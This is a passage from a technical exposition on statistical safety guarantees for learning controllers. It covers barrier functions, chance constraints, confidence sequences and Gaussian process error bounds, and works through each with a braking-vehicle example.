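A barrier function h solves this by assigning each state a number that is positive only if the system can still stay safe. For the vehicle, h can be the remaining distance minus the stopping distance. With 50 m left at 24 m/s, h is 50 − 48 = 2 m. With 10 m left at 20 m/s, h is −23 m, so a collision is already unavoidable.

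*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to systems with random disturbances. At every state where h is zero or more, the controller must have an input that gives a probability of at least 1 − ε that the next value of h is at least α times the current one. Because α lies between 0 and 1, h may then shrink in one step but not become negative. If the controller always uses such an input, the probability of staying safe for k steps is at least (1 − ε)^k.

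The proof writes this probability as a product of the probability of being safe at step 1, the probability of being safe at step 2 given safety at step 1, and so on. If the system has been safe so far, its state is in the set where h is zero or more. The one-step bound holds at every state in that set, so each factor is at least 1 − ε.

This argument requires the disturbance at each step to be drawn independently of the past, so it does not cover a model error that persists along the trajectory. The argument still holds if violations at different steps depend on each other.

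For a total risk of 1 per cent over an hour, the formula again gives a limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step. At this level, the required margin depends heavily on how much the engineer knows about rare disturbances. If the next value of h is normally distributed, its mean must be 5 standard deviations above the required level. Mestres and colleagues also use Cantelli's inequality to give a condition that needs only the mean and variance and holds for every distribution. This condition requires a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, or about 1,900. For a risk of 1 per cent per step, the margin is 2.3 standard deviations under the normal distribution and 10 under Cantelli's inequality. Knowing only the mean and variance may be enough for a short manoeuvre, but it is practically useless for an hour of operation.

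Recorded disturbances are another source of information. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows how the system responds to a disturbance but not how likely each disturbance is. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a name for guarantees with two levels of probability. The method searches for a barrier function with m adjustable parameters that meets the one-step condition for every recorded disturbance.

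With a confidence of at least 1 − δ over the recorded disturbances, the system then stays safe for k steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^k, from every state where h is positive. A sufficient number of recordings is

(2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m).

With 10 parameters and a δ of 1 per cent, limiting the risk to 1 per cent per step requires about 2,900 recordings. Limiting the total risk to 1 per cent over an hour at ten steps a second requires about 105 million, or four months of continuous measurement at that rate. The recordings must also be independent, and measurements taken a tenth of a second apart often are not.

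### Why the bound must hold at every state

The product argument fails if the one-step bound covers only the states visited in tests. Suppose the tests covered only state A, where the next step has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. The system also has a 10 per cent chance of moving from A to an untested state B, where the next step is unsafe half the time. The remaining 89 per cent of the time, it stays at A. Applying the bound for A to both steps gives a safety probability of 0.99², or about 98 per cent. The actual probability is 0.89 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 93 per cent.

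A bound can also cover every state and still be too weak to guarantee safety over a whole trajectory, if the confidence applies to each state separately. Wu and colleagues prove a one-step bound of this kind for general barrier functions. For any state fixed in advance, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random data set. They caution that it does not directly extend to several steps of the actual, random trajectory.

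The bound can fail on different data sets for different states. With 100 states and a δ of 1 per cent, every data set could have one state where the bound fails, and the trajectory may pass through that state. The data also determine which states the method certifies, so nobody can specify the relevant states in advance.

The multi-step theorem avoids this with a stronger requirement. The barrier function must be linear in its parameters and meet the one-step condition for each recorded disturbance at all states in the safe region. With confidence 1 − δ, the condition also holds throughout the region for a new disturbance with probability at least 1 − ε. This bound does not depend on which states in the region the trajectory visits, and the probabilities for successive disturbances multiply.

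### Infinite horizons

For any ε > 0, (1 − ε)^k approaches zero as k grows. The system may still never fail, because ε is only an upper limit on the risk at each step. But if the next step is unsafe with probability at least p > 0 from every safe state, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at most (1 − p)^T. This approaches zero as T grows, so eventual failure is certain.

A system that takes ten steps a second, with a constant risk of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step, has a 1 per cent chance of a violation in the first hour. The chance is 21 per cent after a day and 50 per cent after 69 hours. If the risk falls quickly enough, the system may never fail. For example, if the risk is 0.5 per cent at the first step and halves at every later step, the total risk stays below 1 per cent however long the system runs.

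Mestres and colleagues point out that no controller can keep a system safe indefinitely if disturbances are unbounded, because the state will leave the safe set in finite time with probability one. For example, if normally distributed noise pushes a vehicle around a bounded area, the chance that the next push moves it outside is always above some fixed positive level, wherever the vehicle is. They therefore state their guarantee for a finite number of steps.

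If disturbances are bounded, the total risk can stop growing with time. Once the braking vehicle has stopped before the wall with its brakes on, no ordinary gust of wind will move it. Such states form a robust invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any disturbance within a known range. Braking at 6 m/s² from 23.8 m/s, the vehicle stops within four seconds, or 40 steps at ten steps a second. If the risk at each of these steps is at most 0.025 per cent, the total risk is at most about 1 per cent, however long the vehicle then stands there.

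*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that some starting state has a positive probability of remaining safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. The proof assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded, that the system responds continuously to its state and the disturbance, and that every part of the known disturbance range has a positive probability.

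If there is no robust invariant set, then from every state in the safe set, some possible sequence of disturbances drives the system out. Under these conditions, there is also a fixed number of steps N and a probability p > 0 such that the system leaves within N steps with probability at least p, wherever in the safe set it starts. It faces this risk every N steps, so it eventually leaves with probability 1.

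Their guarantee first limits the risk that the system fails to reach the robust invariant set safely. If reaching the set takes at most K steps, each with a risk of at most ε, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K, and the exponent no longer grows with how long the system runs.

One of their examples can be checked by hand. The safe set is a disc of radius 1. At each step, the state's distance r from the centre is multiplied by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where d is a random disturbance between −1 and 1. The largest possible factor is 0.9 + r², which is at most 1 when r is at most about 0.316. The disc of that radius is therefore a robust invariant set, and it covers a tenth of the safe area.

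At a distance of 0.45, the largest factor is 1.10, so repeated extreme disturbances could push the state out of the safe disc, and a worst-case analysis cannot certify this starting point. But d has a standard deviation of only 0.07, and the distance usually halves at each step. With an ε of 3 per cent, Wu, Ong and Xue certify that the state remains safe for ever with a probability of at least 0.97², or 94.09 per cent. The earlier finite-time method gives a bound of 0.97^k for k steps, which is below 5 per cent at 100 steps.

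Even 94 per cent is very cautious, because the first step would miss the inner disc only if the disturbance were almost five standard deviations above its mean.

The certified area shrinks as the required safety probability rises. On average over three repetitions, the method certified 86 per cent of the safe disc at some level, but only 43 per cent with a safety probability of at least 0.8. The guarantee requires the exact dynamics and a hard limit on the disturbances. If that limit comes from a learned error bound, the set is guaranteed to be invariant only as long as the bound holds.

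### The planned sequence and the re-planned one

A predictive controller plans again after every input, so a guarantee for a whole planned sequence concerns a future that usually does not happen. Calafiore makes this explicit in his theorem on safety over one horizon, which bounds the probability of a violation if the planned inputs, with their built-in corrections for errors, "were applied over the prediction horizon".

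The plan and the actual run can have very different risks. Consider a controller whose every plan has a joint violation probability of 1 per cent:

- If each plan takes all of its risk at the first step, the controller incurs a risk of 1 per cent at every update. With independent disturbances, the probability of a violation over 100 updates is 63 per cent.
- If each plan takes all of its risk at the last step, the controller never carries out the risky part, because the next plan postpones it again. The actual probability of a violation is zero.

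To cover the re-planned system, Calafiore first proves that if the controller has a permitted plan now, the probability that none exists at the next update is at most ε. If the first prediction error stays within the tube, the controller can build a new plan by taking the rest of the old one, correcting it for the observed error and adding one final step. The tube and the set of permitted final states must meet certain conditions for this new plan to satisfy all the constraints. The optimiser may find a better plan.

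If the risk of failure at each update is at most ε given everything that has happened before, the probability of any failure over T updates is at most Tε. The updates do not need to be independent. A failure means either a violation under one of the plans or the absence of a permitted plan, so the bound also counts cases where nothing has gone wrong physically. A controller that drifts into conditions where its recorded errors are no longer representative would not meet the requirement on the risk at each update.

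For an hour of updates at ten a second, a total limit of 1 per cent again requires an ε of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, now for each plan. The limit can be very loose because successive plans overlap. If each plan covers 20 steps, a step can belong to as many as 20 plans, so the sum may count one large disturbance 20 times.

Calafiore describes how to obtain safety over an infinite horizon with a backup controller, though he does not claim such safety himself. The main controller may choose only inputs that put the next state in a robust invariant set of the backup for every disturbance within a hard limit. If an error leaves the tube, the backup takes over and keeps the system safe from then on. As in the infinite-time result, this works only if the hard limit is correct.

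Schildbach and colleagues avoid the accumulation of risk by bounding the expected share of unsafe steps, which is a weaker guarantee than safety over the whole trajectory. Many stochastic predictive controllers place a separate chance constraint on each predicted step, but carry out only the first step of each plan before replanning. If the probability that the next state is unsafe is at most ε at every update, the expected share of unsafe steps is also at most ε. This holds even when the steps depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

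Their controller plans against a new random sample of scenarios at each update. Earlier methods usually required the risk at each step to be below ε with high confidence, and their actual violation rates stayed far below the permitted level. Applying the constraint to the average violation rate over time removes this excess caution. In a problem with one decision variable, such as the entry speed in the braking example, 19 scenarios are enough to keep the average risk at 5 per cent, but 90 are needed to keep the risk at each step below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

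The method assumes that a permitted plan exists at every update. Schildbach and colleagues concede that this assumption appears restrictive in theory but consider it often reasonable in practice, for example in buildings. The average rate is also a poor guarantee for anything that must never fail. At ten steps a second, a rate of 5 per cent allows an average of 1,800 unsafe steps per hour, or three minutes.

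### Policies that use up the permitted violations

An optimiser tends to use all of a cost budget, and it may likewise use all of the permitted risk if violations save money or effort. Suppose a vehicle must stop before the wall in at least 95 per cent of episodes, and its controller minimises average brake wear. The controller could satisfy the constraint and reduce wear by braking normally in 95 per cent of episodes and not at all in the other 5 per cent.

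In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) study this behaviour, which earlier work had also reported. They illustrate it with a choice between two actions. One has a cost of 0 and is always unsafe. The other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. The policy must be safe with a probability of at least 25 per cent.

The standard solution chooses each action half the time. It is safe with a probability of exactly 25 per cent and costs 0.5 on average. Always choosing the second action would double both the probability of safety and the average cost, so the optimiser does not select it. A safe run costs 1 under both policies, and the deliberate failures lower the average only because failing itself adds no cost.

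Schmid and colleagues also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach a target around obstacles within 15 steps, with a probability of at least 60 per cent and as little movement as possible. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes stayed near its starting point and otherwise took a long, careful route. In one layout, the movement measure averaged 0.73 in failed runs and 9.21 in successful ones.

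This is a milder failure than a planned crash. The experiments count a run as unsafe if the robot hits an obstacle or does not arrive in time, and in most of the failures that the objective penalised least, the robot barely moved. The optimiser would favour crashes in the same way if the objective penalised them least.

Schmid and colleagues propose minimising only the cost of safe runs. Under the new policy, the robot took shorter routes closer to the obstacles, and its failures were mostly accidents on the way to the target. With this policy, in the same layout, the average cost was 4.10 for failed runs and 7.04 for successful ones. Across four layouts, the cost of successful runs fell by between 1 and 24 per cent. The average cost over all runs rose because the robot no longer saved effort by staying at the start.

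Whether this is an improvement depends on the violation. The standard objective is reasonable when a building exceeds its comfort temperature for an afternoon, because the energy saved is a real benefit. An objective for an aircraft, however, should not count fuel left unused because of a crash as a saving.

If the total left out only the cost of unsafe runs, the optimiser could lower the total by making a run unsafe once its cost became high. Schmid and colleagues therefore also let the optimiser exclude high-cost safe runs from the total. These excluded runs do not count towards the required 60 per cent either, so making them unsafe brings no advantage.

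## Error bounds that hold at every time and every state

A guarantee for a whole run needs an error bound that holds every time the controller relies on it. So far the braking vehicle has computed its bound once, from 25 measurements of a single braking strength. A vehicle that keeps learning computes a new bound after every stop, and one that can choose where to brake will pick the place where its bound looks most favourable. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is not valid in either case.

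### Recomputing an interval after every measurement

After t measurements, the vehicle's 95 per cent interval for its braking strength θ is θ̂ ± 1.96/√t m/s². If an engineer fixes t in advance, the interval misses θ with a probability of 5 per cent. But if the engineer recomputes the interval after every measurement, the probability of at least one miss is 8 per cent after two measurements, 19 per cent after ten and 37 per cent after 100. This probability grows more slowly than it would if the vehicle estimated θ afresh before each episode, because successive averages share most of their data.

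Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show the same effect in 10,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 random draws. They focus mainly on A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product and often watch results continuously as visitors arrive.

A margin of any fixed number of standard errors is certain to miss eventually. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest errors of an average, measured in standard errors, keep returning to the curve √(2 ln ln t). The curve rises very slowly, from 2.3 at a million measurements to 2.5 at a billion, but it has no upper limit, so it passes every fixed multiplier. It reaches 4 only when the number of measurements has about 1,300 digits, so the theorem matters little in practice for a margin of four standard errors. A margin of 1.96, however, is already unreliable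 within the first hundred stops.

Only overestimates lead to a collision, and they are as likely as underestimates. A vehicle that updates its estimate after every stop and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from it therefore has at least an 18 per cent chance of colliding in its first 100 episodes.

Choosing when to stop measuring makes this worse. Suppose the true braking strength is 6 m/s² and a manager wants an entry speed above 24.5 m/s, which is unsafe. The engineers could keep measuring until the lower end of their interval exceeds 6 and permits that speed. They will always succeed if they measure for long enough, even without falsifying any data.

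A 95 per cent guarantee for the interval can mean either that, for every t, the interval at time t contains θ with a probability of 95 per cent, or that, with a probability of 95 per cent, the interval contains θ for every t. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the key difference between these similar statements is that the second puts "for every t" inside the probability statement. Howard and colleagues prove that the second statement is equivalent to 95 per cent coverage at every stopping time, however the engineers use the data to decide when to stop. The engineers in the example would obtain the unsafe speed with a probability of at most 5 per cent if their intervals met this condition.

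### Dividing the failure probability among the measurements

The simplest fix uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the vehicle will use its interval at 100 known times, a miss probability of 0.05/100, or 0.0005, for each interval keeps the probability of any miss to at most 0.05. A normal variable falls more than 3.48 standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.0005. At n = 25, the standard error is 0.2 m/s², so the half-width of the interval rises from 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 to 3.48 × 0.2 = 0.70 m/s².

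If nobody knows how long the vehicle will run, the shares have to shrink over time so that their sum stays finite. A common choice is

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these shares add up to exactly δ. With δ = 0.05, the first interval may miss with a probability of 3 per cent, but the 25th with only 0.0049 per cent. The 25th interval therefore needs a multiplier of 4.06 and a half-width of 0.81 m/s². Covering all future times makes this interval as wide as dividing δ equally among 1,028 times would.

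The union bound is easy to use because it holds however the misses are related, but it is often looser than necessary because it adds up the probabilities as if no two misses ever occurred together. For example, the average of 26 measurements includes all 25 measurements from the previous average, so if one interval misses, the next probably does too.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals that all contain the true value, at every time simultaneously, with the stated probability. The idea goes back at least to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. One way to construct such a sequence is to bet against every possible value of the braking strength:

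1. Take a candidate value c and start with a stake of 1. Choose a number λ, and after each measurement y multiply the stake by exp(λ(y − c) − λ²/2). With the vehicle's noise, this factor is a likelihood ratio: the probability density of the measurement if the braking strength were c + λ, divided by its density if the strength were c.
2. If c is the true value, the factor has an average of exactly 1. The bet is fair, and the expected stake after the next measurement always equals the present stake. A process with this property is a martingale.
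3. Ville's inequality limits how often a fair bet can produce a large gain. A martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For δ = 0.05, imagine gamblers who stop as soon as they have 20. Their average holding cannot exceed 1 in a fair game, so at most one gambler in 20 can get there.
4. Nobody knows in advance which λ will work best. The gambler therefore spreads the stake over all values of λ, in proportion to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A mixture of fair bets is still fair. After t measurements, the total stake is exp(t²d²/(2(t + 1)))/√(t + 1), where d is the distance between the average θ̂ and the candidate c.
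5. The interval at time t contains every candidate against which the stake is below 20. The true value drops out only if the bet against it reaches 20, and the probability that this ever happens is at most 5 per cent.

At t = 25, the stake is exp(12.02d²)/5.1, which reaches 20 at d = 0.62. The half-width is therefore 0.62 m/s². For general t, solving the same equation gives

√((t + 1) ln((t + 1)/δ²))/t.

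The table compares the four intervals. The last column gives the entry speed if the estimate is 6 m/s² and the vehicle subtracts the whole half-width.

| Interval with δ = 5% | Times at which it holds simultaneously | Half-width at n = 25 | Half-width at n = 100 | Entry speed at n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | One, fixed in advance | 0.39 m/s² | 0.20 m/s² | 23.7 m/s |
| Union bound over 100 times | The first 100 | 0.70 m/s² | 0.35 m/s² | 23.0 m/s |
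| Union bound over all times | All | 0.81 m/s² | 0.47 m/s² | 22.8 m/s |
| Mixture confidence sequence | All | 0.62 m/s² | 0.33 m/s² | 23.2 m/s |

At both sample sizes, the confidence sequence is narrower than the union bound over 100 time points, even though it also covers every later time. A vehicle that uses it can brake in any number of episodes with a total collision risk of at most 5 per cent, as long as θ stays the same. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once, the vehicle may also use the highest lower limit it has computed so far, so an unlucky measurement need not make it slow down again.

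No confidence sequence gives the narrowest interval at every sample size. The engineer has to choose the variance of the mixing distribution in step 4 before seeing the data, and that choice determines the sample size at which the sequence performs best. Choosing it to give the narrowest interval at 10,000 measurements reduces the half-width there from 0.039 to 0.030 m/s², but increases the half-width at 25 measurements to 3.5 m/s², which is too wide to be useful.

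The law of the iterated logarithm also limits how narrow a confidence sequence can become. Howard and colleagues give a formula whose width shrinks at the fastest possible rate, apart from a constant factor:

1.7 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/t).

At 25 measurements, the formula's half-width is 0.78 m/s², which is wider than the mixture's, and it becomes narrower only after about 300,000 measurements. Howard and colleagues do not recommend using the formula unless a simple expression is essential. Their numerical version of the mixture method keeps the interval at most twice as wide as the ordinary one over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

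The method also works when the noise is sub-Gaussian rather than normal, because Ville's inequality still holds if the average factor in step 2 is less than 1. Sub-Gaussian noise has tails that are, in a precise sense, no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It includes all noise with mean zero and a known hard limit.

### States chosen because they look safe

The same problem arises when a controller compares many states at once. Suppose the vehicle can brake on any of 1,000 stretches of road. The controller has 25 independent measurements from each stretch and chooses the stretch with the highest estimated braking strength, because this allows the highest entry speed. The true strength is 6 m/s² everywhere, but the controller has only the estimates.

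For a stretch fixed in advance, an ordinary 95 per cent interval gives a collision risk of 2.5 per cent. But the highest of 1,000 estimates is too high by an average of 0.65 m/s², more than the margin of 0.39, and the vehicle is almost certain to crash on the stretch it selects:

| Number of stretches | Average error of the highest estimate | Probability of a collision with a margin of 0.39 m/s² | Margin from the union bound |
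|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 0.39 m/s² |
| 10 | 0.31 m/s² | 22% | 0.56 m/s² |
| 100 | 0.50 m/s² | 92% | 0.70 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 0.65 m/s² | Almost 100% | 0.81 m/s² |

The ordinary interval is a pointwise bound, which holds with the stated probability only at a state fixed in advance. The union bound turns it into a uniform bound, which also covers whichever state the controller selects. For 1,000 states, each interval can have at most a 0.00005 probability of missing, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 4.06. The resulting margin of 0.81 m/s² again limits the collision risk to at most 2.5 per cent.

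Because the normal distribution has thin tails, a million states would require a multiplier of only 5.45. If the engineer knew only the variance of the noise, the multiplier would grow with the square root of the number of states.

This is another example of Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse. In general, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The estimate for that option is correct on average, so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best true value, and therefore at least as high as the true value of the option chosen.

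The curse biases estimates, but a controller can keep the bias from affecting safety without removing it. In the example with 1,000 stretches, the chosen estimate still averages 6.65 m/s² after the union bound is applied. The larger margin lowers this to 5.84 m/s², which is safe.

Another remedy is to make 25 new measurements on the chosen stretch and ignore the old ones. The choice is then fixed before the new data arrive, so a margin of 0.39 is enough. But if the vehicle rejects the stretch and repeats the test elsewhere until one passes, it is selecting again. (Repeated tests on a single held-out data set raise a related problem.)

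### Filling the gaps between grid points

A union bound works for 1,000 temperatures but not directly for every temperature between 0 and 40 °C, because there are infinitely many. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) solves this with a grid and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change, for example to 0.1 m/s² per degree.

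With 1,000 evenly spaced grid points, every temperature lies within about 0.02 degrees of one of them. If the true braking strength and its prediction each change by at most 0.1 m/s² per degree, the error changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per degree, so it differs from the error at the nearest grid point by at most 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 m/s². The bound also multiplies the posterior standard deviation by 4.06, so a small further term covers changes in that standard deviation between grid points.

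A finer grid makes the gaps smaller but adds grid points to the union bound, which is usually worthwhile. Using a hundred times as many points reduces the gap term for the function and its prediction from 0.004 to 0.00004 m/s² and raises the multiplier from 4.06 to 5.03. Lederer and colleagues use a slightly larger multiplier, √(2 ln(M/δ)) for M grid points. For a system with six state variables and 1,000 grid values for each, M is 10¹⁸ and the multiplier is 9.4. The grid appears only in the proof, so a computer never has to go through these points, and the final formula can be evaluated at any state.

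The error bound requires a Lipschitz constant for the true function, which can come from a source such as a simplified physical model, or from a probabilistic limit that Lederer and colleagues derive from the Gaussian process. They also assume that the true function is a random draw from that Gaussian process, so the normal multipliers follow from the prior.

### One formula for all times and states

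SafeOpt and similar algorithms need an error bound that holds at every time and every state, because they compare many settings in every round. An interval of two posterior standard deviations either side of the mean contains the true value with a probability of about 95 per cent at one state and one time, and only if the function is drawn from the prior.

The bound that meets this need has the form

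|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all states x and all times t, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where μ_t and σ_t are the posterior mean and standard deviation after t measurements. In their work on SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues derive the following factor from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, written here with a limit B in place of the exact norm:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

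Here B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the true function f, and the guarantee does not apply if the true norm is larger. R describes the size of the sub-Gaussian noise, and λ is the noise variance that the user enters into the regression. The kernel matrix K_t contains the kernel's value for every pair of measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The probability is over the measurement noise, while f is fixed.

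The two parts of β correspond to two sources of error. Gaussian process regression pulls its prediction toward the prior mean, and B limits the error this causes. The other part of β accounts for the error from noise. In the proof, noise affects the prediction at every state through one common quantity, and a martingale argument bounds this quantity at all times. The same bound applies to every state, so the proof needs neither a grid nor a union bound over states.

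The logarithm of the determinant measures how much we could learn about the function from the data. For 25 measurements at the same temperature, with a prior variance of 1 and λ = 1, the determinant is 26 and its logarithm is 3.3. If the measurements were instead at 25 different temperatures with practically uncorrelated braking strengths, the determinant would be 2²⁵ and its logarithm 17.3. The second data set covers more of the function, but its noise can distort the prediction in more ways.

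The kernel formula extends the confidence sequence's betting argument to all temperatures, and at a single temperature their noise terms match after allowing for the regression's shrinkage. With all 25 measurements at 10 °C and R = 1, the noise part of β is √(3.26 + 5.99) = 3.04. The posterior standard deviation there is 0.196 m/s², so noise contributes 0.60 m/s² to the bound. The confidence sequence had a half-width of 0.62 m/s². The regression shrinks the average of the measurements toward the prior mean by a factor of 25/26, and multiplying the half-width by this factor also gives 0.60 m/s².

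Deriving β from a limit on the norm makes the margin considerably larger. The smallest limit that allows the swing within 5 degrees in the earlier temperature example is B = 2.3, which gives β = 5.34. If the prediction is 6 m/s² everywhere, the vehicle enters at 22.3 m/s at 10 °C, 13.1 m/s at 15 °C and 8.1 m/s at 30 °C, compared with 23.7, 21 and 20 m/s for the unproven value β = 2. The difference is small only where the vehicle has data.

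### How the formula developed

The formula comes from research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes a noisy reward for that option only. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved two kinds of result. For a function drawn from the Gaussian process prior on a finite set of D states, they set the squared multiplier to

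2 ln(Dt²π²/(6δ)).

This is a union bound over states and times, with the same shares δ_t as before. For 1,000 states at t = 25 and δ = 5 per cent, the multiplier is 5.8.

Their other result covers a fixed function with a limited RKHS norm, which is the case that robust control usually needs. It uses the maximum information gain, γ_t, defined as half the largest log-determinant that any t measurements could produce. The multiplier is

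√(2B² + 300γ_{t−1} ln³(t/δ)).

This result also requires a hard limit on the noise. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the bound for this case "quite loose".

In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári instead used a self-normalised bound for linear functions. This kind of bound measures the accumulated noise relative to the amount of information in the chosen inputs. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) calls theirs the prototypical example in the bandit literature. Their bound uses the same kind of mixture as the confidence sequence above, but over several dimensions.

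Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, extended the argument to kernels. Many kernels correspond to infinitely many dimensions, and the bound for linear functions grows with the dimension. In their setting, the mixture would also have to change as data arrive, which would invalidate the argument at data-dependent stopping times. They instead mixed over random functions and random sequences of numbers simultaneously. Their factor is

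β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The remaining problem was that γ, a maximum over all possible measurements, is hard to compute. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe pointed out that a controller usually needs its bound only after collecting the data. They therefore kept the log-determinant of the actual measurements instead of replacing it with the maximum.

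For 25 measurements with a prior variance of 1 and λ = 1, γ cannot exceed 12.5 × ln 2, or about 8.7, whatever the kernel. The next table uses this limit where a formula requires γ. Its values are for B = 2.3, δ = 5 per cent and measurements all taken at 10 °C. The noise is assumed never to exceed 1 m/s², which satisfies every formula's noise condition.

| Source of the factor | Information term | Factor β |
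|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | Maximum over all possible data | 797 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | Maximum over all possible data | 7.3 |
| Formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis | Actual data | 5.3 |

A factor of 797 would imply a margin of 156 m/s² at 10 °C, although the braking strength is only about 6 m/s². This helps explain why engineers who started from the first theorem replaced its factor with 2 or 3, even though doing so removed the guarantee. They have less reason to do this with a factor of 5.3.

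Fiedler and colleagues later found that Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, published in 2012, already implied a bound at least as good as those of 2017 and 2021, but machine learning researchers had seldom used it. The original version of the 2021 formula also omitted a division by √λ and a factor in the determinant. With λ = 0.01, this made the noise part of β at least ten times too small. The researchers corrected the formula, but anyone who had used the first version with a small λ would have had an invalid margin.

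### Measurements that the controller chooses itself

Standard statistical formulas often assume a measurement plan fixed before any results come in. A learning controller chooses its measurements based on earlier results. It may avoid a road after one poor stop, or measure again where another result might show that a higher speed is safe.

Such choices can bias even a simple average. Suppose the vehicle measures its braking strength and stops if the result is above the true value, but otherwise measures again and averages the two results. The vehicle does not know the true value, but a target speed could happen to lead to the same rule. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 m/s², the final estimate is 0.2 m/s² too high on average. Each measurement is unbiased, but the vehicle takes a second one only when the first is too low, so averaging halves the average error of low first results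 and leaves high ones unchanged.

The martingale argument remains valid because the controller chooses the next input before the next noise value arrives. Similarly, a gambler at a fair table can vary the stakes in response to every previous outcome without gaining an advantage. Chowdhury and Gopalan's condition allows each input to depend on all past data, but requires the new noise, given this past and the chosen input, to be sub-Gaussian with a known R, which implies that its mean is zero.

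The condition can fail in practice. If the brakes heat up during a series of tests, one weak stop makes another likely, and the deviations no longer average zero given the past. Neither the controller's freedom to choose its inputs nor more measurements would help with this.

A bound for a plan fixed in advance can be looser than one that allows free choice. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also provide a formula for fixed plans, without the log-determinant. For the 25 measurements at 10 °C, its noise term is 1.34 m/s², more than twice the 0.60 m/s² from the formula that allows free choice. It is larger because the proof is cruder and limits the total size of all 25 noise values instead of their effect on the prediction. For suitable kernels, other bounds for fixed plans grow only logarithmically with the number of measurements.

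### What free choice costs

The log-determinant in β can grow quickly for kernels that allow rough functions. The sharper bounds for fixed plans led Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi to ask in 2021 whether this growth was necessary when the learner chooses its own inputs, or only a result of the proof.

Lattimore gave a partial answer in 2023. According to *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026), he proved that the penalty is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem. His result concerned a direction that did not correspond to any single input, on a domain that grew with the number of measurements. The original problem, with separate measurements, remained open.

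Hu and Simchi-Levi solve it by constructing a case where the wide bound is necessary. Each input has two coordinates. The true function is linear in the first and does not depend on the second, but the kernel also allows rough variation in the second. The measurement plan uses a fixed sequence of second coordinates and sets each first coordinate based on the noise in earlier measurements. This correlates the inputs with the noise and pushes the estimated slope away from its true value.

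With probability at least 6/11, the error at one point fixed in advance is at least a constant times B + (R/√λ)√γ posterior standard deviations, where γ is now the largest possible log-determinant without the factor of one half. This lower bound grows at the same rate as the known upper bound. Depending on the kernel's smoothness, the required multiplier can increase with the fourth root of the number of measurements, so 10,000 times as many measurements would make it about ten times as large.

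This worst case is unusual because the measurement plan has to know the true function to calculate the past noise exactly. A real controller does not know that function, and there is no reason to design one that picks misleading measurements. But a theorem that allows every rule for choosing inputs must also cover this one, so it cannot guarantee a much narrower interval for every kernel. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the interval must be similarly wide for the squared-exponential kernel or for the Matérn kernels often used for rougher functions.

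A controller can avoid some of it by measuring in batches. If it chooses a group of inputs before seeing any of their results, the noise in those results cannot influence the choice, so narrower bounds can apply. However, the controller then reacts more slowly to what it learns.

### When safety limits the evidence

A bound that is valid at all times may still never become narrow enough to be useful. Saligrama studies this problem for controllers that must stay safe while they gather evidence. In the braking example, full braking is both the safe action and the informative one, so each stop improves the estimate. In other systems, the informative actions use up the safety margin.

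Saligrama's example is a device that heats up. In each round, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and a fixed maximum and earns a reward of u. The command uses θu² of the device's thermal headroom, where θ is 0 for a healthy device and positive for a worn one. The headroom must not fall below zero. After each command, the controller observes θu plus normally distributed noise.

For example, suppose a worn device has θ = 1, the initial headroom is 4, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the largest command is 1. As long as the device might be worn, the sum of all u² must not exceed 4. The standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum, so it cannot fall below 0.5 while the controller stays within this limit. Healthy and worn devices are therefore at most two standard errors apart.

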